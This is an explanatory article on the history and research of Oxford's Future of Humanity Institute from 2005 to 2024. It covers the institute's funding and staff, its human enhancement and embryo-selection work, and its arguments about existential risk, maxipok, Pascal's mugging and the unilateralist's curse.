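# The Future of Humanity Institute: its research from 2005 to 2024 and its influence

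## What was the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. It had four research staff in its first years and about 40 people in total at its largest. They came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and other fields, and they wrote about subjects that few academics then studied, such as human extinction, machines far more intelligent than people, copying brains into software, and the apparent absence of alien civilisations. Much of this work related to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential for a good future.

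*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history, written by an insider who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, is the main outside history. Ough drew on interviews with former staff and also put questions to the university.

### A three-year project

The money came from James Martin, a British computing expert who had studied at Oxford and made a fortune lecturing, writing and consulting on information technology. In 2005 he endowed the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, to fund research on the large problems of the century. Ough describes the gift as the biggest the university had received up to then. Sources disagree on its size. The Independent reported £60 million in *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's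 biggest problems*, and Ough puts it at more than £70 million. Newman (2010) gave $100 million in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*. If the gift was made in dollars, currency conversion would explain most of the disagreement.

The endowment was to yield about £3 million a year. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, described a plan for a small central staff and a group of research institutes that could change over time. Nearly all the institutes would receive three years of funding based on a project outline. FHI became one of these institutes, and its funding had the same three-year term.

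Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He had already come across Martin when Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin intended to fund research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he also sat beside Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) repeats the story but notes that Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

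Within Oxford, the institute answered to two bodies. The Martin School funded it and gave it the role of looking out for long-term, overarching questions, while its sister institutes worked on particular ones such as ageing or the environment. The Faculty of Philosophy was its administrative home. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and its grants passed through the faculty's accounts. Until 2021 the institute worked from Littlegate House, a plain office block in the city centre, at first sharing offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

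### The researchers

Five people stayed long enough to shape much of the work. Bostrom, who grew up in Sweden, studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg before taking further degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. He was also a transhumanist, part of a loose community that wants to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. His first papers on existential risk predate the institute.

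Anders Sandberg, who wrote the final report, is another Swede from the same transhumanist circles, with a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm. He arrived in January 2006. Ough counts him among Bostrom's earliest hires, although his University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty staff page, *Anders Sandberg*, lists him at the Uehiro Centre until 2007. The two groups shared a corridor and a project, so the difference was probably slight.

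Toby Ord trained as a computer scientist and then turned to philosophy. He helped to found effective altruism, a movement and research field that looks for ways to do the most good with given resources, and co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income to causes they judge effective. Eric Drexler, an engineer, was already famous for his work on nanotechnology, especially the idea of manufacturing objects with atomic precision. Ough calls him an early hire, but Sandberg dates his arrival to 2011. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, also came in 2011, the first of two researchers the institute hired for technical work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

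Ough describes Bostrom as a maker of categories, Ord as a relentless quantifier and Drexler as someone who began with a blueprint and worked towards practicalities. Associates with posts elsewhere, including the economist Robin Hanson and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, added to this range of approaches.

### From four people to forty, and closure

Until about 2010 the institute consisted of Bostrom and three salaried researchers, funded by whatever grants they could find. Its first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford team studied cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or other means to improve memory, attention and reasoning. Sandberg acknowledges that the institute did some research in these years to pay the bills. The staff wrote what the grants required and spent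 their remaining time on the questions they cared about. Their work on those questions led to a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (running a mind as software by scanning a brain and simulating its functional structure) and a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

Sandberg also calls the period very prolific, citing a tally of 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. That is a lot for a handful of people, though some of the work was presumably under way before the institute opened. The tally also doesn't show how focused the work was, and the same report quotes a complaint from inside the institute that it was scattered because the institute had to pursue academic funding.

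The second period began around 2011, when the institute turned towards AI. Enhancement still attracted academic and public interest, but the staff had come to think it would likely have much less effect over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. The change was also partly accidental. In 2009 Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript circulated among the participants. The finished book, *Superintelligence*, became a bestseller in 2014.

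The institute then grew, setting up a biosecurity group and, in 2017, a programme on AI governance (the rules, institutions and norms that shape how AI is built and used). In 2018 it started a scheme that gave young researchers two years to work on questions of their choice. It also began to fund doctoral students across the university. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors, who came and went. Sandberg's report includes a floor plan from October 2019, labelled as the point of maximal density.

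The institute shrank in its third period. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising, though it occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation. Research continued, with the biosecurity group working on COVID-19 and others starting a programme on digital minds (actual or possible minds that run on computers). But people who left were hard to replace, and the governance team, by then the largest, moved out of the university in 2021. According to Ough, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by mid-2022.

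The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after the faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had made the decision on that basis.

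### Money

The institute's early funding was modest for a group with such a wide reputation. By Sandberg's figures, the Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million for a study of the danger of a whole insurance market relying on the same risk models, and private individuals gave about £760,000 before 2016. This came to a little over £4 million in a decade. In 2015 the institute's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and the European Research Council awarded a further €2 million.

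The institute's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave it £1.62 million in March 2017. The institute was then taking in and spending about £1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). In July 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded it up to £13.4 million over three years, the largest donation in the faculty's history. The institute received less than that maximum. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists $12.25 million as committed, with the remainder conditional on successful hiring, and Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant stayed unspent because the faculty limited recruitment.

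### How the mission changed

The institute rewrote its statement of purpose every few years, and Sandberg has collected the versions. On its first website, in October 2005, it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", and planned to study how technology might change human beings and the human condition. That wording suited a group whose main grant concerned enhancement. By 2008 it had a blander mission, to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions for humanity". In 2011 its stated goal was to clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future.

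Later mission statements were more practical. At a strategy meeting in 2011, the staff agreed that the institute was primarily about improving the future of humanity. Three years later, they thought they should perhaps add "understanding". The 2016 version said that researchers should choose questions that were critically important for humanity's future, unduly neglected, and on which they had some idea of how to make progress. The 2017 version was shortened to a line about exploring "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". The last version, from 2020, kept that aim and added a claim to be world-leading.

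Sandberg thinks the goals stayed fairly constant and that research was always the means. But the stated aim changed from evaluating humanity's prospects in the first version to finding ways of securing them in the last ones. The later aim depends on more assumptions: that the far future matters morally, that people alive now can influence it, and that they can learn how through research.

### Four basic ideas

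Existential risk covers more than extinction. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if societies recovered, because most of humanity's potential would remain. Researchers use the broader term global catastrophic risk for a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover.

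Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term outcomes. One example is whether a government should try to speed up technological progress in general. Faster progress brings cures and wealth sooner, but it may also bring dangerous weapons before anyone has worked out a defence. An ordinary policy analyst might compare the benefits and harms over twenty years, whereas a macrostrategy researcher asks which effect matters more over centuries. Researchers in this field spent much of their effort looking for crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would radically change which actions look best. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down.

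Since outcomes so far ahead are uncertain, the researchers often reasoned in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one health programme is certain to save 1,000 lives, while another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 500,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of the second is 0.01 × 500,000, or 5,000 lives, which is five times that of the first, even though the second will almost certainly achieve nothing. People disagree about whether this is a reason to back long shots or to doubt the measure.

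Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Sandberg introduces it with the idea that the wellbeing of future people counts as much as that of people alive today, so buried waste that poisons a village in 500 years is as bad as waste that poisons one now. Many people would accept this, but longtermism requires two further claims, that the future could hold very many people and that present actions can predictably make it better or worse.

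Together, these ideas explain why a small group of philosophers thought extinction deserved so much of their time. With about 8 billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten thousand would save an expected 800,000 lives. If a hundred times as many people would otherwise live after them, the project would protect a further 80 million lives in expectation. But nobody can directly measure a change of one in ten thousand, and a reader who gives no weight to people who may never exist would count only the 800,000.

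## Why did the institute begin with human enhancement?

The institute began with human enhancement because the topic interested its founders and had funding. Bostrom and Sandberg both came from transhumanism, and the European Union's ENHANCE grant paid for work close to what they wanted to do. Other philosophers also recognised enhancement as a subject, which helped because the small group, as Sandberg recalls, felt it had to publish papers its academic neighbours could follow.

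The field already had opposing camps. The introduction to Savulescu and Bostrom's edited volume *Human Enhancement* (2008) contrasts transhumanists with bioconservatives, who think people should not substantially alter human biology. The institute's papers mostly support the transhumanist side. Some are surveys, such as Bostrom and Roache's "Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement" (2008). The more original ones offer methods for checking whether there is a good reason for an intuition against enhancement.

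### The reversal test

If scientists found a safe, affordable way to raise human intelligence, many people would still expect the results to be bad on balance, because cleverer people might get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many such judgements come from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They considered only the consequences of enhancement and left open whether it might be wrong for some other reason.

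Bostrom and Ord drew their evidence for status quo bias from psychology and economics. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those used to reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among those used to unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Customers with frequent power cuts may have adapted to them, so the survey doesn't prove irrationality. Bostrom and Ord accepted that single studies like this have other explanations, and relied on the larger body of research.

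The test applies to someone who thinks that increasing a trait would have bad consequences overall. If that person thinks decreasing it would also be bad, they believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, and they should explain why. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument depends on the idea of a local optimum, a level from which any small change makes things worse. A trait such as memory or lifespan could take many values, and usually only a few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current human average were one. The argument is weaker for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

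Some opponents of change pass the test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit, and houses, clothes and vehicles fit current heights, so people have a reason to leave height alone. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they have not chosen. He seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they do now, so he isn't treating the present level as ideal.

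Bostrom and Ord then added a double reversal test. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply. It will cause mild brain damage in everyone, but a new gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. People will recover from the damage and, because the therapy is permanent, end up more intelligent than before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord asked whether people should put fresh poison in the water to prevent this.

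Almost everyone would say no. Yet the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without being poisoned, so anyone who welcomes one result and rejects the other needs to point to a relevant difference. The status quo can mean either the present level of a trait or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and the example separates the two. People must act to preserve their level of intelligence when the poison arrives, but once it leaves, their intelligence rises unless they act to prevent it.

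### How a defender of the status quo can reply

Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution has already found the best ratio of heart size to body size, but they reject the reply that it has done the same for intelligence. Reading and abstract reasoning matter far more now than they did to early humans, and evolution favours traits that aid reproduction, whether or not they make life better.

Another reply is that change can be too expensive to be worthwhile. The United States might reasonably keep its customary units even if metric ones are better, because switching would be expensive. Similarly, more intelligent children might need new school curricula. But schools rewrite their curricula anyway, and the benefits of greater intelligence would outlast the one-time expense.

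A defender can also object that enhancement is risky, because nobody knows what a more intelligent population would do. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unknown effects include benefits too. A group of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, could not have foreseen music or medicine if they had debated whether to become as clever as us. More intelligent people might also be better at stopping pandemics. This is probably their weakest answer, because the same abilities would help people make weapons, and the thought experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

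Some philosophers hold that we have reason to benefit people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, but no reason to create better-off people in place of others. On this view, choosing a more intelligent child does not benefit the child, who would otherwise not have existed, though it might benefit parents and others. There is still a case for enhancing existing people, since they would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint.

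Bostrom and Ord think the double reversal test takes account of all four replies, because someone who refuses to add fresh poison has presumably already weighed the costs and risks of greater intelligence. They do not consider at length another reply, that favouring existing things is not always a bias. People often keep an old building or a family tradition even when they could replace it with something slightly better. It is harder to feel this way about an average test score, but some people may feel this way about human nature as a whole.

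Enhancement might increase inequality if only the rich could afford it. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Opponents who say no must explain why the rich now have exactly the right level of cognitive ability. In a footnote, they concede that this argument works only for people who are already better off. Making someone of average welfare either better or worse off would increase inequality, so that person's current welfare really is a local optimum for equality.

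### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) saw some truth in the belief that nature knows best, since even ordinary medicine often fails. They proposed that anyone planning an enhancement should first answer the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They gave three kinds of answer.

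Evolution adapted the body to trade-offs that have since changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's head before caesarean sections were available. A treatment that gave people more mental energy but burned more calories might therefore have been harmful in the past and useful now.

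*Value discordance* arises because evolution favours traits that spread genes, whereas people want other things as well. Contraception is the clearest example. A drug that made people more compassionate might be another, because sparing an enemy could have been dangerous for an early human but might be good for society.

*Evolutionary restrictions.* Evolution cannot produce some improvements, such as a titanium skeleton. A smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily, so natural selection may be unable to eliminate the organ gradually, although a surgeon can remove it at once. Evolution can also be slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

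If none of these answers fits, the proposed enhancement probably has a hidden cost. Bostrom and Sandberg are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, for example, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists poorly understand its other functions. They are more cautious than Bostrom and Ord in *The Reversal Test*, because they put the burden of proof on those who would change a trait rather than those who would keep it as it is. However, plausible stories about prehistoric life are easy to invent and hard to check. A good answer removes one reason for suspicion, but only trials can show that a treatment is safe.

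### How much could parents gain by choosing an embryo?

Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, estimated the effects of one possible method in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can test a few cells from each embryo and add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score.

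According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the relevant spread among sibling embryos has a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, compared with 15 in the general population. They simulated 10 million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points over choosing at random.

The result is easy to reproduce. On a bell curve, the highest of 2 random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 10 is 1.54 above it, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the expected gains are 4.2, 11.5 and 18.8 points. Going from 2 embryos to 10 adds about 7 points, and another 90 embryos add only about 7 more. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, explains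 that each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the current best, and usually beats it by less when it does.

The gain also depends on how well the score predicts IQ. About half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings, so the expected gain is roughly

15 × √(*v*/2) × *m*,

where *v* is the share of all variation in IQ that the score captures and *m* is the multiplier for the number of embryos (0.56, 1.54 or 2.51). Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to a *v* of one half. No score available in 2014 came close to that, so their figures are best read as a ceiling.

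Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumed that common genetic variants could explain one third of the variation in intelligence, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 9 IQ points. With the best genetic score available in 2016, the gain was about 3 points. That figure applies only if the chosen embryo becomes a child, and some embryos are lost in storage, fail to implant or miscarry. Allowing for these losses reduced the estimated gain to 0.39 points in one group of real IVF patients and 0.68 in another.

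More recent estimates from a sceptic and an advocate are similar. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, assumes that genes account for 14 per cent of IQ differences within families, and calculates that selecting from ten embryos would add at most about 6 IQ points. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of much stronger genetic methods, gives gains of about 2 points for two embryos, 6 for ten and 10.5 for 100. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, which would give at most 4.6 points on the sceptic's assumption, before any losses.

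Although this is still unsettled, polygenic selection is already in use. The first child from it was born in 2020, and Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, reports that clinics and companies offer tests to parents who want embryos deemed healthy or intelligent. Ishii expects use of the tests to grow despite substantial clinical uncertainty, and thinks policymakers should consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that appear late in life. Savulescu has long supported genetic selection, but he co-wrote *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* (Polyakov, Amor and colleagues, 2022), which called the technique "not ready for prime time".

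Shulman and Bostrom also discussed a way around diminishing returns. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would create new combinations of genes, so the gains could accumulate over several generations without anyone being born in between. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *iterated embryo selection*, Shulman first described the current form of the idea in 2009, and the main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. The children might also have little genetic connection to the parents who raised them.

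### Disability and eugenics

Disability advocates object that choosing against a condition expresses a judgement that people who have it are worth less, or that it would be better if they did not exist. They add that much of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people, and that support may shrink as their numbers fall. Ishii also worries about stigma and about parents treating a child as a product that should meet a specification.

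Defenders answer that wanting to avoid a condition is different from devaluing the people who have it. Bostrom and Ord point out that women already take folic acid in pregnancy to reduce the risk of neural tube defects, and few people regard this as an insult to those who live with them. The comparison is imperfect because folic acid protects a particular child, whereas embryo selection determines which child is born, and many disability advocates dislike that.

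Another objection is that a population might lose unusual kinds of mind that can be valuable to everyone. Gyngell and Douglas (2016) examine this argument from cognitive diversity in *Selecting against disability*. The institute's own work contains some support for it. Bostrom and Sandberg note that dyslexia appears to go with enhanced or atypical visual and spatial abilities, and that the computer industry has given many people with Asperger's syndrome work that suits them. But they also suggest that weakening those visual abilities to improve reading might be a reasonable trade. That trade could be reasonable for one person and still be a loss for the population if every parent made it.

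The word eugenics recalls the twentieth-century programmes under which governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Defenders of liberal eugenics reply that the great wrong was coercion, and that the state should now leave choices about children's traits to parents unless it can show serious harm. Critics doubt that parents would remain free to choose once employers, schools and other parents came to expect enhanced children. Savulescu's position makes this concern harder to dismiss, because he goes beyond defending the freedom to choose. He has argued that parents have a moral obligation, though not a legal one, to select the best children they can, even where society gains nothing.

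Many countries allow embryo selection only to avoid disease. Munday and Savulescu (2021), in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, list Australia, the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland and France among them. This restriction permits the selection that disability advocates object to most, but rules out selection for intelligence.

### Why the work wound down

Besides the rising priority of AI and global catastrophes, Sandberg gives another reason why the institute moved away from enhancement around 2010. The academic debate had settled into several fairly fixed positions, with no consensus in sight, so further papers were unlikely to change many minds. The end of the ENHANCE grant in 2008 presumably made the change easier, because the staff no longer had to produce research on the subject.

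Some enhancement work continued. Sandberg joined colleagues at the Uehiro Centre in studying drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic attachment, including the danger that others could force them on gay people as a new kind of conversion therapy. Shulman and Bostrom published their embryo estimates four years after the main programme had wound down. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) returned to the question of when people can hope to improve on nature.

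## How did its researchers decide what matters most for the long-term future?

The move away from enhancement was one of many judgements the staff made about what mattered most, and macrostrategy was largely an attempt to make such judgements well. They looked for crucial considerations first, because a single one could make a careful plan worthless. They also relied on very rough numbers, because a factor estimated to be a billion times larger than another is still larger if both estimates are off by a factor of a thousand.

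Sandberg adds that the best available action is sometimes worth many times the second best, which makes choosing well more valuable than people expect. Suppose one project would save 10,000 lives and another 1,000, but nobody knows which is which. Picking at random would save 4,500 fewer lives on average than picking the better one, so it would be worth giving up the chance to save almost that many lives to find out which project is better.

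### Crucial considerations

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a 2014 talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, Bostrom pointed out that successive crucial considerations can point in opposite directions. One of his examples was whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and clean energy, but it could also produce new weapons. If responsible people hold back, less responsible ones may develop it first. If the responsible groups are already ahead, though, more money only leaves less time to prepare defences. But perhaps nobody will prepare until a large project is under way, and an early start would make that project longer, leaving more time to prepare. If superintelligence came first, it might remove the dangers of nanotechnology altogether, so perhaps it is better to wait. Bostrom called such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and he saw no reason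 to think this one was complete.

He thought that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, were especially likely to encounter such ladders. People can learn how to live a good ordinary life from the billions who have tried, but nobody has had any feedback on attempts to improve the next billion years.

Bostrom advised avoiding irrevocable actions, continuing to look for missing considerations, and changing plans less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another may soon reverse it. He also suggested giving more weight to nearer goals while the distant ones remain unclear. This advice is sensible, but if each new step can reverse the last, the current conclusion may still depend mostly on where the researchers ran out of ideas. In one example, Bostrom suggested that a secretary who set up a useful mailing list in Oxford's computer science department might make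 the world worse in expectation, by slightly speeding up AI.

### Astronomical waste

One of the institute's foundational arguments is two years older than the institute. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that utilitarians should care above all about reducing existential risk. The argument has five main premises:

1. With advanced technology, people could settle other star systems and use their energy to support an enormous population.
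2. Those people's lives would be worth living.
3. Each such life adds to the total value of the world, however many others exist and whenever they live.
4. The right aim is to maximise the expected total.
5. Present actions can change the chance that this settlement ever happens.

The first four premises seem to favour haste. Bostrom estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second by Bostrom's rounding. For readers who doubt that software can have experiences,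 he also made a more cautious estimate that assumed 10 billion biological people around each star. The loss is still more than 10 trillion possible lives a second.

The fifth premise reverses the conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically bring settlement forward by only years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of them. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of their expected value, so it is worth a delay of about 10 million years, and Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million. He concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss from delay, but many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's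 entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

The conclusion holds even if Bostrom's numbers contain large errors. If a brain needed a million times more computing power than he assumed, the losses from delay and from extinction would both shrink by the same factor, so extinction would still be far worse.

The comparison depends more on the assumption that a civilisation will probably last for many millions of years if it avoids catastrophe now. If it instead faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century, for ever, it could expect to survive about 99 more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to 100. An extra century for everyone is a large benefit, but far less than 10 million years. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs a reason to think that risk will eventually fall very low, perhaps because people will have spread to many planets.

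### Other moral views

Bostrom thought non-utilitarians could accept the argument too. Someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness can accept it if they think that having more of these things in more lives makes the world better. The argument is also compatible with some discounting of the future.

The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which holds that morality is about benefiting people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, nothing is lost if the 10³⁸ potential people never exist. Bostrom calculated that extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of 6 billion lives, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would have saved 2.4 billion years of life in expectation. He accepted that this benefit, though large, only puts extinction in the same range of importance as poverty and disease.

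He added that if some people alive now have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving until settlement, perhaps because doctors learn to stop ageing, they might gain billions of years of life. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have a strong reason to want rapid technological progress as well as safety, and would have to trade one against the other. This argument depends on a speculative probability and on the idea that a billion years of life is worth vastly more than a hundred.

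Other people think preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness. They find the second premise too weak, because a huge population could be worse than none if a small share of its people had terrible lives.

### The maxipok rule

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument holds even if humanity never settles other star systems. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

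The paper also proposed maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a critique of maxipok from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that Bostrom meant the rule for cases where people act out of impersonal concern for humanity, so following it would not require parents to neglect their children.

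In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared the rule to the way computers play chess. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by simple measures such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Similarly, nobody can calculate what an action will do over a billion years, but it may be possible to tell whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely. He acknowledged that the rule would sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, it might be right to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to avoid a future of extreme suffering.

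### Tiny probabilities and infinite worlds

Bostrom himself published one of the best-known problems for this kind of reasoning in a short dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will pay at one in a quadrillion, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth. Handing over the wallet seems absurd, but Pascal would have to do it to maximise expected value.

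The case for reducing existential risk can look similar, since it also multiplies a small probability by an enormous value. The small probability is usually the difference that one person can make, and the risk itself need not be tiny. Someone who thinks humanity has a few per cent chance of dying out this century has an ordinary reason to worry. But if a donor can change the risk by only one part in a trillion, the case for giving to this cause rather than to malaria prevention may depend entirely on the size of the future.

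Voting offers a partial defence of acting on very small probabilities. Bostrom noted in his talk that voting can be worthwhile even if the chance of deciding the election is one in several million, because the result affects millions of people. However, past elections provide some evidence about how often a single vote matters, and nobody has a comparable record of averted extinctions. Sandberg acknowledges that the mugging problem has obvious implications for whether it is rational to study exotic risks.

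There are ways to refuse the mugger, but they cause other problems. A person could ignore every probability below one in a million, but would then ignore a million separate dangers that each have a one in two million chance of happening, even though there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Alternatively, the value of an outcome might have an upper limit. A low enough limit would justify refusing the mugger, but it would also greatly reduce the value of a future with 10³⁸ lives.

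Infinite ethics raises a more basic difficulty, because an infinite universe may already contain infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. Adding 10³⁸ happy lives to an infinite number leaves the same infinite number, so comparing totals cannot show that saving humanity is better than destroying it. Even a small probability of such a universe makes the expected total infinite or undefined.

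The natural reply is to count only the difference that an action makes. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that the expansion of the universe seems to leave only a finite amount of matter within reach, so on current physics this difference is finite. But current physics could be wrong, and any chance of helping infinitely many people outweighs every finite benefit, so the mugger's trick works again. Bostrom set infinite cases aside in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* and later wrote a long paper on them. No one has found a solution that most philosophers accept.

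### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who agree about what matters can do harm if each acts alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued that such harm is likely whenever any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everyone. For example, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia but had not when Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two in 1859. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

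Their model is simple. An act has a true value *V*, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each agent estimates *V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent goes ahead only if the error is greater than 1, and the probability of that is about 16 per cent. The probability that all *N* agents hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one acts is

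1 − 0.84ᴺ.

For five agents this is about 58 per cent, and it keeps rising:

| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The group in the model goes wrong because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, even though no agent is selfish or biased towards acting. The problem also occurs in reverse when any one agent can block something good, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

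The numbers hold only if the agents' errors are independent. If all twenty agents read the same reports and make the same mistakes, they behave like one agent and the risk falls back to 16 per cent. Real groups are presumably somewhere in between.

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They could share their evidence first, defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. If the five agents vote and abide by the majority, the chance that they take the harmful action falls from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines.

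Agents who cannot communicate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. If the values of possible acts follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four agents is to act only on an estimate above 1. The chance that someone takes an act worth −1 then falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The group also sometimes misses good opportunities, because the chance that someone takes an act worth +1 falls from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

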